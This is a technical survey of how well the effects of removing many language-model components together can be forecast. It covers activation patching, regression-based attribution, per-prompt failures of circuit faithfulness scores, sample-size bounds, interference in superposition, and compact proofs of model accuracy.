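Could a forecaster work out the interactions from many single patches of different sizes? Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that this is impossible in a simple case. Suppose head A feeds head B, and a single number describes each head's output. When the experimenter changes A's output $a$, B's output follows it along the line $b=ma+c$. When the experimenter changes B, A stays at its original value $a_0$. The term

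$$(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

is zero in every one of these experiments. Any multiple of it could be part of the true formula for the margin without affecting a single measurement, yet it would generally change the result of patching both heads. For cubic formulas in two variables, single patches can determine at most 7 of the 10 coefficients. With five heads, they can determine at most 16 of 56.

Real connections aren't exactly linear, so single patches carry some information about this term. That information was weak in the 185 runs that Kadu and colleagues examined in GPT-2 small and two Qwen models. In 171 of those runs, the term's mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching as under single patching.

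A proposed direct test measures the margin four times. The first two measurements keep the upstream head unchanged, with the downstream head at its original output and then at a replacement output. The other two repeat this after the upstream head has changed. If the downstream head's effect is the same in both cases, the value measured with the original upstream head can be reused after that head changes. In the connection from an S-inhibition head to a name mover, the effect changed by only 2.6% of its typical size in the median run.

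This result is compatible with name movers depending strongly on S-inhibition heads, because S-inhibition works mainly by changing what the name mover writes, and the test holds that output fixed. A forecast of the effect of removing both heads may therefore be more useful if it first predicts the name mover's new output and then that output's effect on the margin. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

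### Fitting a linear model to joint removals

If a forecaster is going to remove many components together, it may be better to learn from joint removals from the start. An influential method of this kind is COAR (component attribution via regression), from Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. For each input, it removes many random subsets of components, records the margin each time, and uses linear regression to find the weights $w_i$ and constant $b$ that best fit

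$$\text{margin after the removal}\approx b+\sum_{i\ \text{still present}} w_i.$$

Shah and colleagues tested it mainly on image classifiers, where the margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Every removal in the training data took out the same fraction of the components.

| Model | Components | Removed each time | Random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 10% | 50,000 |
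| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 5% | 100,000 |
| Vision Transformer | 82,944 | 5% | 200,000 |

They then removed new random subsets and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured margins. COAR's average correlation was higher than that of each of the four alternatives on all three models and at every removal fraction they tested. One of the alternatives was to sum the separately measured effects.

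The advantage arises because each weight is an average over many damaged models. With pairwise interactions only, and each component missing independently with probability $p$, the regression gives

$$w_i=E(i)+p\sum_{j\neq i}I(i,j).$$

In ResNet-18, each weight describes the effect of removing a component when about 230 others are also missing. The weights therefore depend on the fraction removed. The table shows this for the earlier backup example. Its last two columns give the losses predicted by linear fits to removals in which each component is missing 10% or 50% of the time.

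| Removal | True loss | Sum of single effects | Fit at 10% | Fit at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 1.6 |

Training on larger removals improves the forecast for the pair but worsens the forecasts for single removals. Neither fit forecasts all three removals accurately, so a forecaster should train on removals about as large as the planned one. Random subsets are also a poor test for a planned removal of related parts. If each part has a 5% chance of being removed, a particular pair is removed together in only about one in 400 subsets, so an error for that pair barely affects the average error.

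A high correlation doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. If every predicted loss were half the true one, the correlation would still be 1.

### When to add pairs

Erramilli's two tests on pretrained models lead to opposite decisions about whether to add interaction terms for pairs. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, the fitted model included interactions between groups of heads and reproduced the finding that backup heads matter more once the name movers are removed. However, of the three pairs of groups tested, the interaction between name movers and negative name movers improved predictions of new removals the most.

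The measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues are consistent with this. Patching negative name mover 10.7 raised the margin by 1.25 logits in the intact model but lowered it by 0.27 once the name movers were gone, an interaction of about +1.5. The largest interaction they report between the name movers and a backup head is +0.6. This makes sense if the negative heads counteract the name movers, because they would have little left to oppose once the name movers are gone. The interaction between the name movers and 10.7 is therefore probably the best one to add first to a forecast for this circuit, even though the backup heads are better known.

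In the other test, on how interventions change refusal in Qwen2.5-7B, an additive model with a fitted correction explained 98.3% of the variance in held-out responses. Adding pairwise terms did not detectably improve it, so Erramilli kept the simpler model. In another test, a correction as simple as multiplying gradient-based estimates by one fitted number raised the explained variance from 82% to 96%.

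### Choosing sets to test

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 triples, too many to test for every task. A good test includes random sets of the same sizes as the planned removals, along with some sets whose members are likely to interact.

The model's weights can suggest such sets. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) scores how well the directions one component writes align with those a later component reads, and groups strongly connected heads into communities. One community in GPT-2 small contained two of the three name movers and all five induction heads. Induction heads let the model continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed the previous occurrence. Ablating the community removed 94.7% of this copying ability.

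Without using any text, the grouping therefore picked out heads that matter for copying. The 94.7% doesn't show whether these heads' effects are additive, because that requires comparing the joint loss with the sum of their separate losses. The figure also includes the effects of other heads in the community.

### What to report

A forecast of joint removals is hard to use or check without four pieces of information.

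- **The intervention.** This includes the kind of ablation, the source of any replacement values, the token positions affected and the components held fixed. The two studies of name movers and backups used different replacements, so their losses in logits aren't directly comparable.
- **The sets tested.** The report should give their sizes and how the researchers chose them. Good results on random sets of eleven heads would say little about a set containing both name movers and their backups.
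- **The held-out error.** An error in logits is more useful than a correlation alone, along with the largest misses and whether the figures describe averages over prompts or single prompts. If the sets vary in size, a useful comparison is a forecast based only on the number of components removed, since larger removals often do more damage.
- **The range.** This covers the prompts, the fraction of components removed and the strength of the intervention. A model fitted to removals of 5% of components needs a new test before anyone uses it for 20%.

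Suppose that, for zero ablation of three to eleven random heads on the indirect object task, the sum of the effects of removing each head alone was within 0.2 logits of the measured average loss for 95 of 100 new sets. If the sum was 0.63 logits too low when the name movers and backups were removed together, the report should also give that error, so that readers don't apply the 0.2-logit margin to that set.

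## Why a good average can hide bad forecasts for single prompts

Forecasts of joint removals are usually for an average over many prompts. The predicted average can be accurate even if the forecast is poor on every prompt, because overestimates on some prompts cancel underestimates on others. An accurate average therefore doesn't help someone who needs the margin on a single prompt.

Much of the evidence comes from research on circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them (edges), that researchers propose as the explanation of a behaviour. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues traced for the indirect object task are the best-known example. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the margin is left. This share is the circuit's faithfulness:

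$$F=\frac{m_C-m_0}{m_M-m_0},$$

where $m_M$ is the full model's margin, $m_C$ the circuit's, and $m_0$ a baseline, such as the margin with everything ablated. Some studies, including that of Wang and colleagues, set the baseline to zero.

Suppose the model's margin is 3 logits on every prompt, and a circuit gives a margin of 6 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. The circuit recovers 200% of the margin on one half and 0% on the other, so its average faithfulness is 100%, even though it is wrong by 3 logits on every prompt. A circuit that gave 3.1 on one half and 2.9 on the other would get the same score while being wrong by only 0.1 logits on each prompt.

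### The indirect object circuit, prompt by prompt

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of the average margin. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) looked at the individual prompts behind such averages. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores were in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case too.

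The score also depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Two hypothetical prompts show why:

| | Model's margin | Circuit's margin | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 2.05 | 1.75 | 85% or 288% |

Dividing the average margins gives 85%, and averaging the two percentages gives 288%. The second figure depends mostly on prompt 2, even though the circuit's error is 0.4 logits there and 1 logit on prompt 1. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they tried the second on the same circuit.

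The kind of ablation can also change which circuit looks best. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size found by an automated method, and checks whether ranking them by faithfulness gives the same order as ranking them by their behaviour on held-out prompts. In one set of circuits, the misranking rate was 24.4% with resample ablation and 46.2% with mean ablation.

An average can hide a pattern in the errors on single prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the full next-token probabilities of a model with those of a circuit made of some of its components. It measured the difference with the KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Across all combinations of 1,000 indirect-object prompts and 1,000 sources of replacement activations, the divergence averaged 5.15, but it exceeded 9.25 for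 1% of the combinations and reached a maximum of 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest that some components outside the circuit become active only in such contexts.

### A score that gets worse as the circuit grows

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a more puzzling failure. One of their tasks is subject–verb agreement, where the model should prefer a plural verb after a plural subject. They measured the probability of plural verbs minus that of singular verbs, and recorded how much this difference changed when the subject went from singular to plural. If the change is $Q_M$ in the model and $Q_C$ in the circuit, the circuit's unfaithfulness is

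$$U=\left|1-\frac{Q_C}{Q_M}\right|=\frac{|Q_C-Q_M|}{|Q_M|}.$$

For each prompt, researchers built circuits of increasing size from the edges with the largest estimated contributions, ignoring sign. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, the unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 when they added more, compared with 1 for a circuit with no edges.

Wu and colleagues attribute such extreme scores to a small denominator, which must be part of the explanation. $Q_C$ and $Q_M$ are each a difference between two probabilities, so both lie between −1 and 1 and they can be at most 2 apart. A score of 80 is therefore possible only if $|Q_M|$ is at most 0.025. Their other prompts fit this explanation, since the worst scores tended to occur where $Q_M$ was close to zero, even though the gap $|Q_C-Q_M|$ tended to be larger on prompts with a large $Q_M$.

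But the denominator is the same for every circuit on a given prompt, so it can't explain why the score got worse. The gap must have grown about 300-fold as the circuit gained edges. It must also have closed again, because a circuit with every edge is the full model, which has a score of zero. The edges still missing when the gap was largest therefore together offset the circuit's error.

Opposing edges would produce this pattern. For example, suppose that four edges have additive effects of +0.040, −0.039, +0.030 and −0.030, for a total of 0.001:

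| Edges in the circuit | Circuit's effect | Gap | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 39 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with two edges matches the model only because the two missing edges happen to cancel. Wu and colleagues similarly warn that a small circuit can agree with the model on one input by coincidence. They work with absolute scores, so they don't test whether opposing edges are responsible, and interactions between edges could have a similar effect. Looking at the signs of the edges added after the first 31 would be a good first check. On present evidence, the small denominator explains why the score is so large, and opposing edges are a plausible but untested reason for its rise and fall.

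For a whole set of prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the effects before dividing, so that prompts with tiny effects carry little weight. But positive and negative errors still cancel in the sum, so the circuit that recovers 200% on half the prompts and 0% on the rest would have an unfaithfulness of zero. If we instead add up the absolute gaps and divide by the sum of $|Q_M|$, that circuit has an error of 100%, and the influence of near-ties is still limited.

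*Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) proposes a different solution, scoring each prompt as $1-\min(U,1)$. Overshooting and undershooting then count equally, and every score falls between 0 and 1. The same circuit would score 0 on every prompt. But the score can't distinguish a bad miss from a much worse one, and it still depends on the size of the model's effect. On one multiple-choice question, a circuit scored 0 for a miss of 0.14 in probability because the model's own effect was only 0.12. A forecaster therefore also needs the error in its original units.

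### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

A forecast of the model's behaviour should also predict its wrong answers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. The table shows how often four circuits, under mean ablation, gave the same answer as the model. ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automated methods for finding circuits.

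| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published 26 heads | 96% | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 117% | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99% | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 149% | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The overall agreement hides the problem because the model rarely makes errors. The published circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts, but a rule that always picked the right name would agree on 99.1% without reproducing any of the model's errors.

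A circuit can match the model's average margin exactly and still miss most of its errors. Suppose the circuit contributes 3.5 logits to the margin on average and the omitted components contribute zero on average. Suppose also that the two contributions are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.04 logits. The model then chooses the wrong name on 0.9% of prompts. The circuit alone gives the same answer as the model on 99.98% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only about 3% of those it gets wrong. On a typical error, the circuit's margin is low but still positive, and the omitted components push the total below zero.

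For the same reason, the gap can remain even among close calls. Zhang and colleagues matched each error with a correct answer that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The published circuit still agreed with 94.9% of the matched correct answers and only 14.8% of the errors. On some multiple-choice science questions, matching narrowed or reversed the gap. A circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1-8B's edges agreed with 54.9% of the errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the matched correct answers.

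In the indirect object task, Zhang and colleagues traced many of the errors that the published circuit failed to reproduce to particular heads it had omitted. They searched for heads to add back and restored 63 combinations of a head and a token position. On a separate test set with 225 errors, this raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Similar random additions reproduced at most 41.3% of the errors. The restored heads respond partly to the object being given. In "gave a bone to", for example, the researchers replaced what these heads copied from "bone" with what they would have copied from "snack". Such substitutions corrected the name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, which supports the earlier suspicion that the published circuit leaves out the influence of the object.

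Some circuits don't have this weakness. On a task of completing Python function documentation, a circuit found with EAP-IG reproduced 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers under mean ablation. Its faithfulness was 65%, the lowest of the four circuits tested on that task with mean ablation.

### How many prompts an average needs

Even the average is uncertain when it comes from a limited sample. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, estimated this uncertainty for test sets of 200 prompts. They repeatedly drew two random samples of that size from the same test set, with replacement, and compared a circuit's faithfulness on the two. The noise floor is the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded. Across 49 combinations of model and task variant, it ranged from 1.3 to 21.9 percentage points, with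 a median of 5.6. In an excluded case, the floor was about 122 points because the baseline nearly equalled the full model's score, which made the denominator of the faithfulness score close to zero.

A difference of 3 points between two circuits on 200 prompts may be due to the choice of prompts. Halving the noise floor takes about four times as many prompts.

Concentration inequalities apply more cleanly to prompts than to components, which are rarely independent. Prompts are independent if the forecaster draws them that way, however strongly the model's components interact. If the values for $n$ such prompts stay within a known range of width $R$, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that their average is within $t$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ when

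$$n\ge\frac{R^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, about 4,600 prompts are enough to estimate the average margin to within 0.2 logits with 95% confidence, if all margins lie within a range of 10 logits. A normal approximation with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits gives $(1.96\times1.5/0.2)^2$, or about 220. Hoeffding's figure is much larger because it covers even the worst distribution in the range, where half the margins are at each end, while the normal approximation relies on an estimated standard deviation.

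*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) applies the same inequality to faithfulness and patching scores. Asiaee warns that the formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance. A researcher who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good is more likely to be misled. Asiaee also gives a version of the bound that stays valid however often one checks, but it needs about 31,000 prompts in this example. Versions that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times fewer samples in Asiaee's experiments.

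The conditions still need checking:

- The range has to hold for every prompt that could be drawn, so the largest and smallest margins in the sample aren't enough to establish it.
- Prompts that helped to select the circuit don't count as a fresh sample.
- Reusing prompts breaks independence. The 1,000 prompts and 1,000 replacement sources of uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso give a million combinations, but the researchers recommend treating them as only 1,000 independent samples.

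### One prompt, or a new kind of prompt

Measuring more prompts makes the average more precise, but it doesn't bound the error on the next prompt, whether the sample has 220 prompts or 4,600. The standard deviation between prompts is still 1.5 logits. If the margins are roughly normal, a forecaster who predicts the average for every prompt has to allow an error of about 2.9 logits in either direction to be right 95% of the time. Only information about the particular prompt can narrow that interval.

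A sample can still show how *often* single forecasts are bad. The forecaster picks a tolerance, such as 1 logit, and counts the prompts where the error exceeds it. Each prompt counts as 0 or 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality about 740 prompts are enough to estimate the share of bad forecasts to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

One can also bound a percentile of the error. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show that, with 95% confidence, the largest error among 59 independent prompts is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. The same guarantee for the 99th percentile takes 299 prompts. Up to 5% or 1% of prompts, respectively, could still have larger errors, and the bound doesn't limit how large.

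All of these guarantees apply only to the kind of prompt in the sample, so testing more prompts of that kind won't reveal failures on other kinds. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on "The teachers the parent", where the full model gives plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular ones. The circuit gave *singular* verbs 0.22 more. This was one selected pair of prompts, but circuits often fail to transfer. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, differing in wording, complexity or subject matter. The two variants' circuits could be swapped without much loss of performance in only 43 pairs. In one task, where the model has to recall which object is in a given box, a circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 93% on that object and 27% on the eighth.

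### Reporting errors prompt by prompt

A report on a forecast should include the error on each prompt, the spread of those errors, the worst cases, and the share of prompts on which the forecast gives the model's actual answer. That share should be separate for the model's correct and wrong answers. For the hypothetical circuit whose omitted components vary independently, the summary would be:

| Measure | Result |
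|---|---|
| Faithfulness of the average margin | 100% |
| Median absolute error | 0.70 logits |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1.04 logits |
| Error exceeded on 1% of prompts | 2.7 logits |
| Agreement when the model is right | 99.98% |
| Agreement when the model is wrong | 3% |

The report should quote the worst prompts in full, since uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the romantic objects by reading them. It should also give the number of model errors in the sample. At its error rate on this task, GPT-2 small would make about two errors on 220 random prompts, far too few to estimate the last row. Zhang and colleagues solved this by keeping all 884 errors from their 100,000 prompts, sampling 10,000 of the rest, and weighting the results to match the original proportions.

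## Proving that many small errors stay small

Testing on a sample of prompts shows how often a forecast fails, but it can't rule out a large error on the next prompt. A proof that starts from the model's weights could rule one out, because it can cover inputs that nobody has tested. The proof has to put an upper bound on the sum of thousands of small errors, and unless it can show that some of them cancel, that bound is often too high to be useful.

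### Superposition and interference

Many of these small errors may come from the way networks store information. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as whether a text mentions December. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have dimensions. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 perpendicular directions, so if a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap.

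Suppose feature $j$ has the value $x_j$ and a direction $a_j$ of length 1. The network stores the vector $y=\sum_j x_ja_j$, and the dot product with $a_i$ reads feature $i$:

$$a_i\cdot y=x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}x_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j).$$

The last sum is the interference. Each term may be tiny, but there can be many of them.

The triangle inequality limits the total of $m$ errors, each of size at most $e$, to $me$. If the errors have independent random signs, the standard deviation of the total is at most $\sqrt m\,e$, as with rounding errors. For 10,000 errors of size 0.001, the limit is 10 and the standard deviation is at most 0.1. If the correct reading is 0 or 1, an error of 10 would make it unrecognizable, but an error of 0.1 would hardly matter.

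If the signs are random, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the total stays below 0.27 with 95% probability. Raising the limit to 0.59 is enough for a million such totals to all stay within it with the same probability, so random signs can keep the errors small in a very large number of readings at once.

### Random signs in a layer that corrects errors

Hänni and colleagues use this kind of argument to show that a deep network can compute with features in superposition. Without correction, interference could grow exponentially from layer to layer. They therefore design a layer that removes most of it:

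1. The layer reads all $m$ features. Each reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the true value, which is 0 or 1.
2. Each of the layer's $d$ outputs adds up a random selection of the readings, each multiplied by a random sign. If at most $s$ features are active at once, a given reading has a probability of $1/\sqrt{sd}$ of being in the selection.
3. With perfect readings, every sum would be a whole number. The reading errors shift it by $\sum_k\sigma_k\varepsilon_k$, where $\sigma_k$ is the random sign and $\varepsilon_k$ the error of reading $k$. Bernstein's inequality limits this shift to about $\varepsilon$ times the square root of the number of selected readings, ignoring logarithmic factors.
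4. The layer rounds each sum to the nearest whole number. If the shift is less than a third, rounding removes it completely.

(A smaller error remains where several active features share an output, and the proof limits it separately.)

For example, with 100,000 features, 10,000 outputs and at most four active features, each output sums about 500 readings. The triangle inequality guarantees correct rounding only if every reading error is below 0.0007. If the errors have random signs, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that all 10,000 outputs round correctly with at least 95% probability for errors up to 0.0029.

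In this proof, the network is random and the input is fixed, so the guarantee covers even an input chosen to cause trouble, provided the choice didn't depend on the random signs. When few features are active, the proof can also cover every input at once. With 1,000 features and exactly three active, there are about 166 million inputs. If each has a failure probability of at most one in ten billion, the chance that any of them fails is at most 1.7%. For deep networks, the main theorem covers all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

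Here too, training may break the assumption that the signs are independent of each other and of the errors. It could make the errors cancel more than they would by chance, or leave them aligned on inputs that are rare in the training data.

### How many dimensions a reliable reading takes

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives a newer guarantee with explicit constants. The feature directions are independent and uniformly random, and at most $k$ of the $m$ features are active, with values between −1 and 1. Without other noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of dimensions satisfies

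$$d\ge\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

This guarantee applies to any one set of active features chosen independently of the directions. A guarantee for every possible set can't rely on random signs, because in some sets all the features overlap with the target with the same sign. The simplest proof limits the overlap between any two features to $\varepsilon/k$, then adds up $k$ overlaps with the triangle inequality. The table compares the two guarantees for 100,000 features, 20 of them active, with an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%.

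| Guarantee covers | Sufficient dimensions |
|---|---|
| One set of 20 features, fixed in advance | About 2,700 |
| Every set of 20 features | About 88,000 |

The first requirement grows like $k\log m$ and the second like $k^2\log m$. Vompa cites a result by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng that any linear method that has to work for every set needs nearly quadratic growth in $k$, so the difference isn't just due to a crude proof.

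In Vompa's simulations with random directions, the failure rate approached the one predicted by a normal approximation as failures became rare. This supports the calculation but doesn't show that language models have such directions, and Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative. Related features such as "Christmas" and "December" can have similar directions, so that interference helps when they occur together. The same overlap could cause errors on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

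Errors in different outputs can also depend on each other because the outputs share readings. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of features. The layer adds the two readings and checks whether the sum exceeds 1.5. With random directions and very few active features, about $8k\log m$ dimensions are enough for all outputs to be correct with probability approaching 1, but the *expected number* of errors approaches zero only with about $16k\log m$.

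The requirements differ because one extreme reading can cause errors in many pairs at once. Between the two thresholds, almost every draw of directions and inputs produces no errors, but rare draws produce so many that the average is large. Summing the outputs' failure probabilities would therefore overstate the number of dimensions needed for reliability by a factor of two. A better cutoff than 1.5 lowers the two requirements to $2k\log m$ and $4k\log m$.

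### A memory that works despite an empty bound

Gaikwad's associative memory puts numbers on the gap between a triangle bound and the actual interference. The network stores patterns of +1s and −1s and tries to recover one of them from a corrupted copy. The overlap $m_\mu$ between the network's current state and stored pattern $\mu$ is the average product of their entries, so it is 1 if they are identical. In the version used for the experiments, each neuron takes the sign of (roughly)

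$$\xi_i^{\nu}m_\nu^2+\sum_{\mu\neq\nu}\xi_i^{\mu}m_\mu^2,$$

where $\xi_i^\mu$ is entry $i$ of pattern $\mu$, and $\nu$ is the pattern to recover. The first term is the signal, which has size 1 once recovery is complete. The sum is interference from the other patterns.

In Gaikwad's experiment, a network of 500 neurons stored 12,500 random patterns, and the largest overlap between any two was 0.276. The triangle inequality allows interference of up to $12{,}499\times0.276^2$, or about 950, so this bound is too weak to prove even that a perfectly recovered pattern would stay unchanged. For random patterns, though, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.39. In all 50 trials, the network recovered the stored pattern from a copy with 20% of its entries wrong.

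Random signs explain only part of this gap. Dividing 950 by the square root of the number of patterns gives 8.5, which is still far above the signal. The rest of the reduction occurs because most overlaps are much smaller than the largest. A useful bound for a network of this size therefore has to account for both the signs and the sizes of the overlaps.

Correlated patterns can destroy the cancellation. Gaikwad altered a third of the stored patterns by copying each of their entries from the first pattern with a probability of 25%. The altered patterns tend to agree at each neuron, so their contributions no longer average out. The success rate was 98% with 500 stored patterns, 60% with 1,500 and zero with 2,500, although the largest overlap rose only from about 0.24 to 0.37. Recall also failed with photographs converted to black and white. With 10% of the entries wrong, the network recovered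 the right image in every trial with 10 stored images, in 53% of trials with 100 and in none with 1,000.

### Compact proofs for a small transformer

The guarantees so far apply to random networks or random patterns. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove lower bounds on the accuracy of particular trained models. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head, 32 dimensions, no MLP and no normalisation. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

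Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a computation on the model's weights. The argument shows that the computed result can never exceed the true accuracy. The researchers measure a proof's length mainly by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation. Running the model on every sequence gives the exact accuracy, but the resulting proof is very long.

A proof can be shorter if it uses knowledge of how the model works. The attention head gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. The table shows average results for four proofs.

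| Method | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers and bound parts separately | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, allowing for a shared variable | 2 million | 70.2% |

Because attention takes a weighted average, the second proof can check simpler sequences in place of the original. Each contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other number from the original. If the model is right on all of these, it must be right on the original too.

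The third proof groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst one in the group. This loses little accuracy where attention to those numbers is small. The proof also finds the worst value of each part of the calculation separately, which can miss cancellation between parts. Suppose one part contributes +3 when a variable $y$ is 0 and −3 when $y$ is 1, while another contributes −3 and +3 in those cases, give or take 0.1. The total is never below −0.1, but adding the separate minimums gives −6.1.

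The fourth proof avoids much of this loss. For each value of $y$, it moves the average of the second part into the first before finding the minimums. In the example, the first part becomes zero, the second varies by only 0.1, and the bound is −0.1. This doubled the guaranteed accuracy in the table with roughly the same number of operations. The method works because the researchers knew which variable the parts shared and that one part depended mainly on it.

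### Errors without known structure

The matrix that determines the models' attention scores is a product of four smaller matrices. One pattern, the preference for larger numbers, dominates this product. Its singular value, which measures its strength, averaged 7,800, compared with 13 for the next strongest pattern. Replacing the whole product with this one pattern therefore causes only a small error.

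The researchers also tried simplifying the smaller matrices separately and bounding what was left over. Because the bound assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst possible way, it was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became trivial.

In a simplified example, the gap between an entry's worst-case size and its standard deviation grows with each multiplication. Suppose the leftovers are four matrices whose entries are $+e$ or $-e$ with independent random signs, and each multiplication sums over 32 dimensions. After one multiplication, the worst-case size of an entry is 5.7 times its standard deviation. An entry in the product of all four matrices is a sum of 32,768 terms of size $e^4$. Its worst-case size is $32{,}768e^4$ and its standard deviation is $181e^4$, so the ratio is now 181.

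The weights of a particular trained model are fixed, so the proof can't assume that the leftover errors have random signs. Showing that they cancel requires a known reason or a direct calculation. Multiplying out the matrices would show whether they do, but the shorter proof was meant to avoid that work. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing the strict guarantee with heuristic estimates, such as those that assume independence.

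A better bound on the leftover part can make a large difference even when that part has little structure. For the direct path from input to output, which bypasses attention, one simplified proof guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%. Bounding the leftover part more tightly raised the guarantee to 63.3%.

The later paper *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a model with an MLP. The model adds numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. The paper interprets the MLP's sum over neurons as numerical integration, in which the areas of many rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The weights determine the rectangles' widths and heights. Evaluating an MLP on every input takes work proportional to the number of inputs times the number of weights. The aim is to bound its behaviour with work proportional to the number of inputs plus the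 number of weights. This is a harder case than finding the largest number, but it is still a single arithmetic task, and a language model has many layers through which unexplained errors could compound.

### Inputs chosen to align the errors

Any argument from random signs can fail if someone chooses the input after seeing the weights. In the earlier example with 100,000 random directions in 2,700 dimensions, the interference from 20 active features has a standard deviation of at most 0.09. But an attacker could activate the 20 features that overlap most with an inactive one. Their overlaps would add up to about 1.5, so the inactive feature would give a higher reading than the 1 expected from an active feature.

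This doesn't contradict the 99% guarantee, which covers a set chosen independently of the directions. The worst-case guarantee does rule out the attack, but the proof above requires about 33 times as many dimensions for it. An existing model has a fixed number of dimensions, so the worst-case guarantee gives a much looser bound on the error.

The worst case may also overstate what an attacker can do. Attackers usually control only a language model's input text, and perhaps no text activates those 20 features together. A bound restricted to combinations that real text can produce would be more informative, but computing it requires knowing which combinations those are.

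Gaikwad tested the associative memory against an adversary that flipped some of the correct entries in each of ten rounds, after which the network tried to repair them. With 500 neurons and 1,250 random patterns, the worst-case analysis guaranteed recovery if the adversary flipped up to 7.6% of the entries per round. Recovery still succeeded about half the time at 16%, so the guarantee was too cautious by roughly a factor of two. Using typical overlaps instead of the measured maximum gave a predicted limit of 28.5%, which was much too optimistic. An adversary that targeted the entries hardest to repair did no better than one that chose partly at random.

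The compact proof that guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy works by counting sequences on which the model must be right. The guarantee holds for each of those sequences, regardless of who chose it or why. The model might still be wrong on up to 790,000 other sequences, and an attacker could choose one of those.

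## Estimating average output from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggested estimating when a proof's bound is too loose to be useful. In an estimate, researchers can treat quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to think otherwise. For some networks, this is enough to predict the average output from the weights alone, without running the network.

### The presumption of independence

The average of a product is $E[XY]=E[X]\,E[Y]+\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$. A forecaster who knows both averages but nothing about the covariance has no reason to guess that it is positive rather than negative. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) therefore uses $E[X]\,E[Y]$ as the default estimate and revises it whenever a relationship between $X$ and $Y$ is found. All three worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation that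 produced most of the work in this section.

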